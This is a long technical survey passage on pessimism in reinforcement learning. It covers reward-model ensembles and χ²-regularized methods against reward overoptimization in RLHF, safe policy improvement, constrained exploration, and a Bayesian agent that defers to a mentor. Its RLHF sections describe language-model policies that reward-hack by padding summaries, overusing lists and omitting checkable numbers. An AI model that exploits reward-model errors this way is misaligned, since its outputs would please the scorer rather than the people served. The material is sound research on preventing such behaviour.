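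In Coste and colleagues' main experiments, the policy had 1.4 billion parameters, each of five reward models had 44 million and the gold model had 7 billion. In some runs they flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. They first tried best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, selecting by either pessimistic score did not lead to overoptimization, but selecting by the plain average did when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 percent without label noise and up to about 75 percent with it. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold scale, so they are less informative than the shape of the curves.

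With PPO, the pessimistic scores reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, stopping it required a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably.

Eisenstein and colleagues used comparisons by real people for two of their three tasks. They trained 25 reward models of each size, combining each of five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. The largest models were all about 71 percent accurate on held-out comparisons of summaries. But two models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best summary from the same 16 more than half the time. The preference data evidently don't determine how to score responses unlike the ones they contain.

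Ensembles also improved best-of-n selection of summaries. When a single reward model was used to select the summary, a larger reward model scored it higher than one from the original policy 85.3 percent of the time. This rose to 87.3 percent with the average of five models with different fine-tuning seeds, and to 90 percent with five that had different pretraining seeds. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it could share the smaller models' errors, but a separate language model, PaLM 2, also rated the single models significantly worse than the ensembles.

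However, much of this gain came from averaging rather than pessimism. The plain average usually performed best or nearly best, and the minimum did worse overall. Coste and colleagues' results may differ because they selected from up to 12,500 responses, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues selected from at most 64. A larger pool is more likely to contain a response that one model overrates enough to give it the highest average score.

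### Errors that every member shares

Like the networks in MOReL, reward models can agree on a wrong prediction, and then neither pessimistic score corrects it. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such cases after RLHF with ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds:

- About 8 percent of the assistant responses in the preference data were lists. After training, about half of the policy's responses were.
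- Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which leaves fewer claims that could be wrong.

The preference data slightly favored longer summaries, and every reward model extrapolated this preference to summaries far longer than those people had compared. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles can measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the data, where all members may extrapolate in the same direction. RLHF pushes the policy into that region. They conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

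Pretraining several reward models also takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attaches several linear output layers to one shared network and takes the minimum of their outputs. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating uncertainty without an ensemble to save memory and computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with small trainable add-ons for each member (LoRA) resisted reward hacking better than linear layers did, and describes newer designs that combine specialized subnetworks. Members that share most of a network probably also share more errors, so designs that save computation this way may make this weakness worse.

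### A lower confidence bound from comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derive the penalty from the data instead of from disagreement. They assume that the reward is a linear function θᵀφ(x, a) of d known features and estimate the weights by maximum likelihood. As in the linear bandits discussed earlier, the pessimistic value of a policy is its lowest value over a confidence set around the estimate θ̂:

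(φ_π − v)ᵀθ̂ − f √( (φ_π − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ_π − v) ).

Here φ_π is the policy's average feature vector, and f shrinks as √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons. Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the comparisons, where z is the difference between the two responses' features. Adding a small term to Σ makes it invertible where necessary. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the formula measures the policy against a reference vector v.

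They prove that plain maximum likelihood can fail no matter how many comparisons there are. Their example has one prompt and four responses, described here by the two features that vary.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between a₁ and a₂, and the last is between a₂ and a₃. There is a 27 percent chance that a₂ wins the last comparison. If it does, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight, so the policy picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1. The expected loss is at least 0.27 for any n. With v = 0, the pessimistic estimator's loss instead shrinks as 1/√n. At n = 10,000, it penalizes a₂ 100 times as much as a₄.

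This success depends on the choice of v. Setting v to zero makes a₃ the reference, and the data show precisely how a₄ compares with a₃, because they differ in the same way as a₁ and a₂. Zhu and colleagues' rule of thumb is to use the most common feature vector in the data, which here belongs to a₂. The estimator would then penalize a₃ and a₄ heavily and choose a₁ or a₂, losing at least 1 every time. A single comparison can't establish which pair is better, so the choice between the pairs depends on the reference. As in the mirror cases for bandits, pessimism does well if the data connect the best response to the reference.

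The method also assumes fixed features, so it doesn't apply directly when the whole reward network is trainable.

### Why χ² measures coverage better than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, keep an ordinary reward model and change the penalty on the policy. They measure coverage by

C^π = E_π[ π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ],

where π_ref also wrote the responses in the preference data. If ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on responses from π_ref, its average error on responses from π is at most √(C^π ε²), up to a constant. The χ² divergence between the two policies is (C^π − 1)/2, so a χ² penalty directly limits the damage that reward errors can do. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, which grows far more slowly.

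Suppose π_ref gives a certain bad response once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 10 points and makes no other errors. Then ε² is 0.0001. If a new policy gives this response 10 percent of the time, the reward model overrates the policy by 1 point. C^π is about 10,000, so the bound is also 1. The KL divergence is about 1.06, compared with about 8.4 for the largest best-of-n test by Coste and colleagues.

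If rewards lie between 0 and R, a KL-penalized policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about e^(R/β), whereas a χ² penalty limits the factor to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these are 22,000 and 11. (A KL penalty toward a Bayesian imitator fails for a different reason, which a later section explains.)

Huang and colleagues apply the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that skips the separate reward model. DPO treats β log(π/π_ref) as the reward and adjusts the policy until these rewards fit the human comparisons. Their method, χPO, replaces log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio π/π_ref. With suitable tuning, its loss relative to any policy π* is at most of order

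V e^(2R) √(C^π* log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where V limits the range of the implied rewards and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. As with VI-LCB, only the policy used for comparison needs good coverage. The factor e^(2R) reflects the fact that comparisons carry little information when one response nearly always wins. It is already about 22,000 at R = 5.

An example from the same work shows how the two methods differ. Response a₀ has a reward of 0.5 and makes up half of the data. Two very rare responses have rewards of 1 and 0, and the remaining response has a reward of 0. With 1,000 comparisons, about one dataset in seven contains neither rare response, so the fitted reward may swap their values. If it does, at β = 0.07 DPO gives the bad rare response 56 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for χPO. Doubling β reduces DPO's rate to about 3 percent, but Huang and colleagues also construct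 a harder case in which DPO fails at every β.

They tested both methods on summarization, using a policy with 1 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's summary to a baseline summary.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
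| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At each method's best setting, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO's penalty is also stronger at the same β, because it contains the χ² term as well as the KL term. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is much less sensitive to a β that is too small, not that it produces better summaries than well-tuned DPO. This lower sensitivity is useful to anyone who can't test many settings on real users.

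The guarantee also requires people's preferences to come from a single reward function. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function fits. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer such a guarantee for general preferences like these when the data are only assumed to cover one good policy. The learner also needs data about alternative policies to know that a policy is hard to beat.

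### Best-of-N and pessimism at inference time

Developers can also overoptimize a reward model without training the policy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze best-of-N sampling with an imperfect reward model. They prove that the loss relative to a policy π* is at most of order

R C^π* log(R/ε)/N + √(N ε²),

once N is large enough. The first term falls because more samples are more likely to include a good response. The second term rises because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely as before, so the coverage coefficient of its output can be as high as N. In the one-in-a-million example, best-of-10 returns the overrated response once in 100,000 times. At N = 100,000 it does so about 10 percent of the time, and at N = 1,000,000 about 63 percent.

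Huang and colleagues also prove that the second term is unavoidable in some cases. Even with the ideal N, best-of-N can lose on the order of ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method loses only about √(C^π* ε²). If ε = 0.001 and coverage is good, these losses are about 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-N can match the better rate only under the stricter condition that no single response is much more likely under π* than under π_ref.

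Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, applies a χ² penalty while generating responses:

1. Draw N responses and score them with the reward model.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max{(score − λ)/β, 0} is 1.
3. Draw new responses, and accept each one with a probability proportional to max{(score − λ)/β, 0}. Return the first accepted response.

For example, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.005, the threshold is 0.9, so the method rejects every response that scores lower and makes the highest-scoring ones at most 20 times as likely as before. Raising N makes this calculation more accurate but doesn't strengthen the selection, so for a fixed β the guarantee holds however large N becomes. The best β depends on the coverage and the reward error, neither of which the user knows.

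The experiments used math and science questions with checkable answers, so the true reward was known. The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over single responses for the language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 |
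| Llama, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 |

Pessimism helped most with the weakest reward model, where best-of-N did worse than no selection. Across three sets of questions and these four reward models, pessimism had the higher average in 8 of 12 cases, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favors pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but kept N fixed for best-of-N. They suspect that best-of-N does well here because each answer is either right or wrong, and in that case the stricter coverage condition is no harder to meet.

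### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

The reward models so far learn only to fit the preference data, and the pessimism comes afterward. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train pessimism into the network itself. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and looks for the reward function r that minimizes

(average score of best-of-n responses chosen by r) − (average score of reference responses) + β × (prediction loss on the human comparisons).

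Each training step takes the responses that the current reward model scores highest in a batch of samples and lowers their scores relative to those of the reference responses. The last term prevents the scores from falling so far that they contradict the human comparisons. A larger β therefore means less pessimism here. RAMBO trains a world model against its policy in a similar way.

PET doesn't rely on disagreement between ensemble members, so it could in principle correct errors that they all share. For example, if the reward model overrates lists, best-of-n selects lists, and PET lowers their scores unless the human comparisons support them. But PET can only correct errors that best-of-n exposes, and PPO may later exploit others.

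On a standard summarization dataset, PET raised the share of best-of-n summaries preferred to human-written ones from 32.0 to 39.2 percent. Xu and colleagues then ran PPO on the pessimistic reward model without any KL penalty. The resulting policy moved far from the initial policy but performed about as well as or better than DPO and χPO. On a dataset of movie reviews, where the true reward is known, the same approach scored significantly higher than the other methods. A policy can therefore have a large KL divergence and still perform well, so a KL penalty can exclude good policies.

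### Use by laboratories

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Microsoft took part in some of these studies, but the work was experimental and not part of training released products. The policies had at most about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Some laboratories may use such methods in their products, since they don't publish every detail of their training. The KL penalty has a clearer record of practical use. Zhu and colleagues cite OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training kept the policy close to the original model, and argue that their theory of pessimism explains why this helps.

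## Proofs and tests for agents that must stay safe while learning

A KL penalty keeps a language model close to a version that already works. Hospitals and companies also tend to have a policy in place, and they will replace it only with some assurance that the new one isn't worse. Researchers have proved guarantees of this kind for policies learned from a fixed dataset and for agents that keep learning while they act.

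### Improving on a known policy

The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user choose a minimum performance, usually that of the current policy, and an error probability δ. The probability that it returns a policy that performs below the minimum is at most δ.

The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded episodes to search for a candidate policy and the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on that policy's value. If the bound reaches the required minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the current policy stays in place. The test needs separate data to avoid the optimizer's curse.

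The algorithm estimates the candidate's value by weighting recorded returns, as Jin, Ren and colleagues do for single decisions. To get an episode's weight, it divides the candidate's probability of taking the recorded action by the old policy's at each step, then multiplies these ratios together. If the candidate takes each recorded action with probability 0.9 and the old policy took it with probability 0.5, the weight is 1.8 for one step, about 357 for ten and about 127,000 for twenty. A few episodes can therefore dominate the estimate, which makes the lower bound very low unless there are very many episodes.

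On Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the strictest version never changed the policy with 50 episodes but found a safe improvement with 900. A version based on the bootstrap, a common statistical approximation, needed as few as 50 episodes, but its guarantee is only approximate. In repeated use on three tasks, one built from a large company's marketing data, the algorithms wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6 percent of trials, well below the 5 percent that δ allowed. These trials reused old test data to save episodes, which the proof does not strictly permit.

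The guarantee applies to each round of improvement separately. The original paper gave 2δ as the limit on the chance of any error over k rounds. Thomas corrected this to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017). At δ = 0.05, the limit for ten rounds is therefore 50 percent instead of 10 percent.

This method accepts or rejects a whole policy. A hospital with good data on mild cases and poor data on severe ones would prefer to change only the treatment of mild cases. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, make this possible by looking for the policy π with the highest

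min over plausible models m of { value of π in m − value of the baseline in m },

where the baseline is the current policy. The baseline itself scores zero, so the best score can't be negative. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline. Where the data are too thin to support a change, the policy can keep the baseline's action.

Both values in the formula come from the same model, so the test is much less strict than the usual one. Suppose the baseline gives patients between 60 and 80 healthy weeks, depending on which model is true, and a new policy gives two more weeks in every model. The usual test compares the new policy's worst case, 62, with the baseline's best case, 80, and rejects the new policy. It would also reject the baseline if the baseline were compared with itself. Under Petrik and colleagues' criterion, the new policy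 has a guaranteed gain of two weeks.

Sometimes only a randomized policy can guarantee an expected gain. If treatment A beats the baseline by 1 in one model and equals it in another, and treatment B does the reverse, neither treatment alone guarantees any improvement. Choosing between them by a fair coin flip gives an expected gain of 1/2 in both models.

Petrik and colleagues prove that the exact problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast algorithm for it in general. Their approximation makes the problem easy by assuming that the results of the baseline's actions are known exactly. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, object that if the baseline takes each action at least some of the time, the approximation treats the whole model as exact and removes the protection.

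### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues' own method, SPIBB, is simpler. It counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must take that action exactly as often as the baseline does. SPIBB gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among the rest.

For example, suppose doctors give drugs A, B and C to 50, 30 and 20 percent of patients with a certain condition, and the records contain 400, 90 and 3 such cases. With a threshold of 10, SPIBB continues to give C to 20 percent of patients and gives the better of A and B to the other 80 percent. If every count is below the threshold, it keeps the doctors' percentages. A variant may give C less often than the doctors, but not more often. It usually did better in the experiments, though it has no safety proof.

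The theorem for the main version states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most

(4V/(1 − γ)) √( (2/N) log(2SA·2^S/δ) ) − (the improvement that the estimated model predicts).

V is the highest possible value, N is the threshold, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. For a grid with 25 squares and four actions, at γ = 0.95, V = 1, δ = 0.05 and N = 20, the first term is about 128, although no policy can lose more than 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would require an N of about 33 million. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at practical thresholds therefore comes from experiments.

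Laroche and colleagues ran 100,000 trials on such a grid, each with a fresh dataset, and measured the average performance of the worst 1 percent. Planning with the plain estimates beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced a disastrous policy. A reward penalty for rarely tried actions gave excellent averages at one carefully chosen strength, but its worst runs on small datasets fell below the baseline. The SPIBB variant stayed above the baseline throughout.

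Ordinary worst-case planning did worse than planning with no pessimism. Its policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data were densest, and never went to the goal. A policy can have the best worst-case value and still be much worse than the current policy, so a user who needs to match the current policy should judge alternatives by their worst-case performance relative to it.

In random MDPs with a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods were safe by the 1 percent measure. With a poor baseline and little data, they were too cautious, and planning with the plain estimates did better. A neural-network version of SPIBB improved on its baseline in a simulated helicopter task, where standard DQN made the policy worse.

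### A budget for exploration

An agent that learns online can collect the missing data itself, but each experiment may cost something. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that can't afford to lose more than 10 percent of its revenue at any time while it tests new website designs. If the current design earns μ₀ per round on average, the requirement is

total expected reward after t rounds ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t, for every t,

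with α = 0.1 here. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, lets an optimistic rule propose an arm. It then adds up the lower confidence bounds of all the arms played so far and of the proposed arm, and subtracts the required total. If the result is zero or more, the agent plays the proposed arm. Otherwise it plays the default.

With μ₀ = 0.5, the agent must earn 0.45 per round, so each round with the default arm adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried arm has a lower bound of zero, so trying one uses up 0.45 of the budget, which takes nine default rounds to build up.

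| Rounds | Arm played | Guaranteed total | Required total | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | default | 4.50 | 4.05 | 0.45 |
| 10 | new arm | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 11–19 | default | 9.00 | 8.55 | 0.45 |
| 20 | new arm | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0 |

The table assumes that the new arm's lower bound stays at zero. A good arm's bound rises with more trials, and the algorithm applies the new bound to past trials too. If the bound is 0.3 after 200 trials, those trials count for 60 units of reward instead of none. Once the bound passes 0.45, playing the arm adds to the budget. An arm with a mean of 0.6 and noise of variance 1 takes about 3,100 trials to reach that point under the simpler of Wu and colleagues' two formulas, with δ = 0.0001 and four new arms.

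With K new arms and n rounds, the cumulative regret is at most of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L is a logarithmic term. The first part is the usual regret of an optimistic rule, and the second is the price of the constraint. A simpler plan is to play the default arm until the savings cover any loss that later exploration could cause. The guarantee for that plan multiplies the usual regret by 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in this example. For four new arms and a million rounds, without constants and logarithms, the two figures are about 2,080 and 40,000. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra term by more than a logarithmic factor, even if the constraint only has to hold at the end.

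The budget is easy to track in a bandit because pulling a bad arm has no effect on later rounds. In an MDP, an experiment may leave the agent in a bad state, where the baseline earns less than usual. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that returning to the baseline may then not rebuild the budget right away. The budget never recovers if the state is a trap.

### Pessimism about safety and optimism about reward

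A revenue limit treats safety as part of the reward. In a constrained MDP, the agent instead receives a separate cost, such as 1 for every collision, and must keep the expected total cost of each episode below a limit. This separation lets the agent be pessimistic about costs and optimistic about rewards.

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is an early method of this kind. The agent starts with a few settings that it knows are safe and assumes that similar settings have similar effects. Suppose a dose of 10 mg has a side-effect score of 3, the limit is 5, and each extra milligram adds at most 1. Any dose up to 12 mg is then safe. If the agent tries 12 mg and measures 3.5, the safe range extends to 13.5 mg. With noisy measurements, the agent would use the upper end of a confidence interval. If doses between 14 and 16 mg are dangerous, the agent can never safely reach 20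 mg, even if that is the best dose.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) cites tests on real systems in which such methods needed few trials and remained safe. But methods that keep an explicit list of safe policies work only when a policy has a few parameters. For larger policies, some researchers use safety critics, which are neural networks that estimate which actions are safe in each state. Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2020) train such a critic to be conservative. *ActSafe* describes their guarantee as an upper bound on the probability that a policy update breaks the constraint, which is weaker than a guarantee for the whole of training.

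*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) proves a stronger result for MDPs with few enough states to list in a table. The agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state. When planning, it adds a penalty to the estimated cost of rarely tried actions and a bonus to their estimated reward, and it uses the most favorable transition probabilities consistent with the data. The cost limit restricts how many unfamiliar actions the agent can try in one episode.

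At first the penalties are so large that no plan may satisfy the limit. The agent therefore needs a baseline policy whose expected cost, C_b, is known and lies below the limit C. It follows this baseline for a number of episodes of order

S²AH⁴/(C − C_b)²,

where H is the length of an episode. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy it uses then respects the limit, and its cumulative regret over K episodes is at most of order SH³√(AK)/(C − C_b), ignoring logarithms.

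One test problem was a media player that could use a fast network connection for at most five of every ten steps on average. It has 21 states and two actions, and the baseline used the fast connection once per episode. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 550,000 episodes on the baseline. A baseline that used the connection four times per episode would need 16 times as many, because it is closer to the limit. Bura and colleagues ran each method 20 times in simulation and found that DOPE never broke the limit, while a purely optimistic method often did. OptPess-LP, an earlier method with the same kind of safety guarantee, was so pessimistic that it kept using the baseline for long periods.

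The limit applies to a policy's expected cost, not to the result of each episode. If a fatal accident has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy that causes one accident in every hundred episodes meets the limit, so an agent could cause 100 deaths over 10,000 episodes without a violation. A designer who wants to rule out a single disaster needs a limit close to zero, which makes the gap C − C_b tiny. With a limit of 0.01, the formula for the time on the baseline would give at least 88 billion episodes for a problem as small as the media player.

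### From tables to continuous control

Yarden As and colleagues extend this approach to continuous states and actions, such as the positions and forces of a robot. Their agent keeps a set of plausible models of the dynamics. It accepts a policy only if the highest expected cost over those models is within the limit, apart from small changes to policies it has already accepted. It first chooses the accepted policies that lead to the most uncertain predictions. As the uncertainty shrinks, more policies qualify. After a set number of episodes, the agent switches to maximizing the reward.

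ActSafe proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy stays within the cost limit throughout. It also proves that the final policy is within ε of the best policy that the agent can reach by safe expansion. As in the dosing example, this comparison excludes any better policy that lies beyond a dangerous region. The required number of episodes grows at least in proportion to T⁶/ε², where T is the episode length, so doubling T multiplies that number by at least 64.

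In two small control tasks, ActSafe used Gaussian processes, statistical models that give both a prediction and its uncertainty. It stayed within the safety constraints throughout learning, while a version without pessimism and an exploration method with no safety rule both broke them. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than both.

For tasks in which a simulated robot sees only camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian processes with an ensemble of neural networks, which the theorem does not cover. They also gave every method 200,000 steps of initial data collection without penalizing unsafe behavior. After that, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than three other methods, with a slightly lower reward than the best of them. It violated the constraint in only one of three harder exploration tasks. The initial period matters because a network with random weights cannot predict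 which actions are unsafe. With a real robot, a company would have to collect those data under supervision or in a simulator. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) continues research on this problem.

All these guarantees depend on two kinds of prior knowledge. The agent must have a safe starting point, such as a default arm, a baseline policy or a set of safe settings. It must also have a way to infer something about untried actions from past observations. ActSafe assumes the dynamics and costs change smoothly, with known limits on how fast. DOPE assumes a fixed table of states and a fresh start in every episode, so an experiment gives information about later episodes and has no lasting consequences.

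### Two buttons

A small example shows what can happen without such knowledge. An agent must press one of two buttons, and its first press is final. In world 1, the left button gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the right button gives 0. In world 2, the rewards are reversed.

Suppose the agent presses left with probability p. After n steps, its expected regret is (1 − p)n in world 1 and pn in world 2. One of these is at least n/2 whatever p is, so no algorithm has sublinear regret in both worlds. More data doesn't help, because the only informative observation comes after the choice.

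Pessimism doesn't help here, because the worst case is 0 for both buttons. If a third button guaranteed 0.5 per step forever, a pessimistic agent would press it, but its regret would still be n/2 in both worlds. Pessimism can protect an agent from the worst outcome, but it doesn't help the agent find which of two unknown actions leads to the best one.

Proofs of sublinear regret usually rule out traps by assuming that the environment is ergodic, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) warn in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this assumption may have misled researchers, because an algorithm designed for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in one with traps.

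### Why an agent that must become optimal tries everything

One response is to adopt a weaker standard, asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent's value to approach the best value it could still achieve from its present position. An agent that pressed the wrong button meets this standard at once, because no policy could do better from there. The strong version requires the gap between the two values to shrink to zero with probability 1, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time.

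Strong asymptotic optimality ignores past mistakes, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it is dangerous to require it in every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Their theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum possible. Under these conditions, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. The agent is therefore eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many of its abilities to become unable to destroy itself.

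The proof first shows that the agent must try every computable course of action again and again, in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

1. Suppose the agent jumps off a cliff only five times, although it keeps returning to the edge.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the true one until the sixth jump. After that jump, every reward is the maximum forever. If the true world is computable, so is this one.
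3. The agent never jumps a sixth time, so it sees exactly the same things in both worlds and behaves in the same way.
4. In the second world, the best available value at the edge is always 1. The agent's actual value stays below 1 by some margin, because the true world has no heaven.
5. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second world, which contradicts the assumption.

Suppose each jump destroys the agent with probability at least ε. The chance of surviving n jumps is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. At ε = 0.01, it is below 1 percent after 500 jumps. The same argument works for any fixed sequence of actions. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the result covers situations that recur in a positive fraction of all steps. The result applies to all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, including one that repeatedly samples a world from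 its posterior and acts as if that world were real.

The theorem gives no time limit, so the fatal attempt could come after an extremely long time. The theorem also depends on the agent treating strange worlds like the one in step 2 as real possibilities. If its designers exclude those worlds, the agent has no reason to keep jumping. But the designers must then know which worlds to exclude, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that this is possible for an advanced agent in the real world. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. Because he never tried, he could never be certain that he wasn't missing a huge opportunity.

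### Stopping too soon

A Bayesian agent that maximizes expected reward doesn't have to try everything, because it explores only when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that such an agent can explore too little. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) summarizes their result as showing that the agent may never become optimal if it believes it would lose too much by exploring.

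Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 at first but may switch permanently to 1 at some unknown step i. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the switch never happens and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) that it happens at step i. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 forever has a value of 1.

At step 0 there is a 25 percent chance that action 1 already gives a reward. A single trial is therefore worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which is better than 0.5 for never trying. But if the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that action 1 will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another trial is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent chooses action 0 forever. If action 1 starts to give a reward at step 150, the agent misses half of the available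 reward from then on.

The prior can also keep an agent from ever exploring. Suppose an agent's routine gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and the agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that any departure from the routine ends all future reward. A departure is worth at most 0.4, so the agent never tries one and never finds out whether its belief is false. A pessimistic agent would refuse to leave the routine at much lower probabilities, as in the earlier bandit with a possible trap.

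### Why guidance has to come from outside

An untried action may be a trap or an opportunity, and in a general environment the agent's history can be the same in both cases. The agent may suffer permanent harm if it tries the action, or permanently miss something better if it doesn't. A more sophisticated exploration rule can't remove this problem, because the missing information isn't in the agent's data.

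The information therefore has to come from outside the agent. The methods earlier in this section get it from a safe baseline and from limits on how the world can behave. Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that in fully general environments, where such limits aren't available, an agent can't guarantee safety by itself and needs some other external guidance. One option is a mentor who chooses the agent's exploratory actions. The agent then only has to do about as well as the mentor, rather than find the best possible policy. In the two-button example, the mentor can prevent the entire loss with a single press if they know which button is right, but if they have to guess, they do no better than the agent.

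## Proofs for a pessimistic Bayesian agent with a mentor

A mentor can do exploration that is too dangerous for an agent alone, but the agent still needs a rule for when to ask for help and protection when it doesn't ask. Cohen and Hutter's agent, the Bayesian form of pessimism described at the start, gets both from one worst-case calculation. When they published it, Cohen and Hutter knew of no other general-purpose method for avoiding unforeseen failures.

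The agent has a single unbroken history, and each world model may depend on all of it. The proofs don't assume a small number of states or a fresh start after a failure.

### From beliefs to a policy

The agent chooses its own actions as follows.

1. It starts with a countable set of world models, which may be infinite as long as one can number its members. Each model has a positive prior weight, and the weights sum to 1.
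2. After every step, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to what just happened, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1 again.
3. It ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β. These models form the top set.
4. It scores each policy by its lowest value in the top set, and follows the policy with the highest score. That score is the pessimistic value.

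Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are on a scale where a reward of 1 forever is worth 1.

Suppose an agent that chooses drug doses has three models left, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table gives the value of three dosing plans in each model, followed by their scores at three levels of pessimism.

| Plan | Model A (0.6) | Model B (0.3) | Model C (0.1) | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.95 |
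|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High dose | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | **0.9** | 0.3 | 0 |
| Standard dose | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | **0.6** | 0.1 |
| Low dose | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.4** |

At β = 0.5, the top set contains only model A, and the agent gives the high dose. At β = 0.8, the top set also includes model B, so the agent switches to the standard dose. Any β from 0.6 to just under 0.9 gives the same top set. At β = 0.95, the top set contains all three models, and the agent gives the low dose. An agent that averaged over the models would choose the high dose, which has an average value of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for the standard dose.

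### When the agent defers

Before each action, the agent decides whether to let the mentor choose instead. It keeps a second set of models for this purpose, each a guess about the mentor's policy, and updates their weights only when the mentor acts. The decision has three steps.

1. Draw one world model and one mentor model at random, with probabilities equal to their current weights.
2. Compute the value of following that mentor model in that world model.
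3. Defer if this value exceeds the pessimistic value plus a random positive amount, for example one drawn evenly between 0 and 2. If the pessimistic value is zero, defer in any case.

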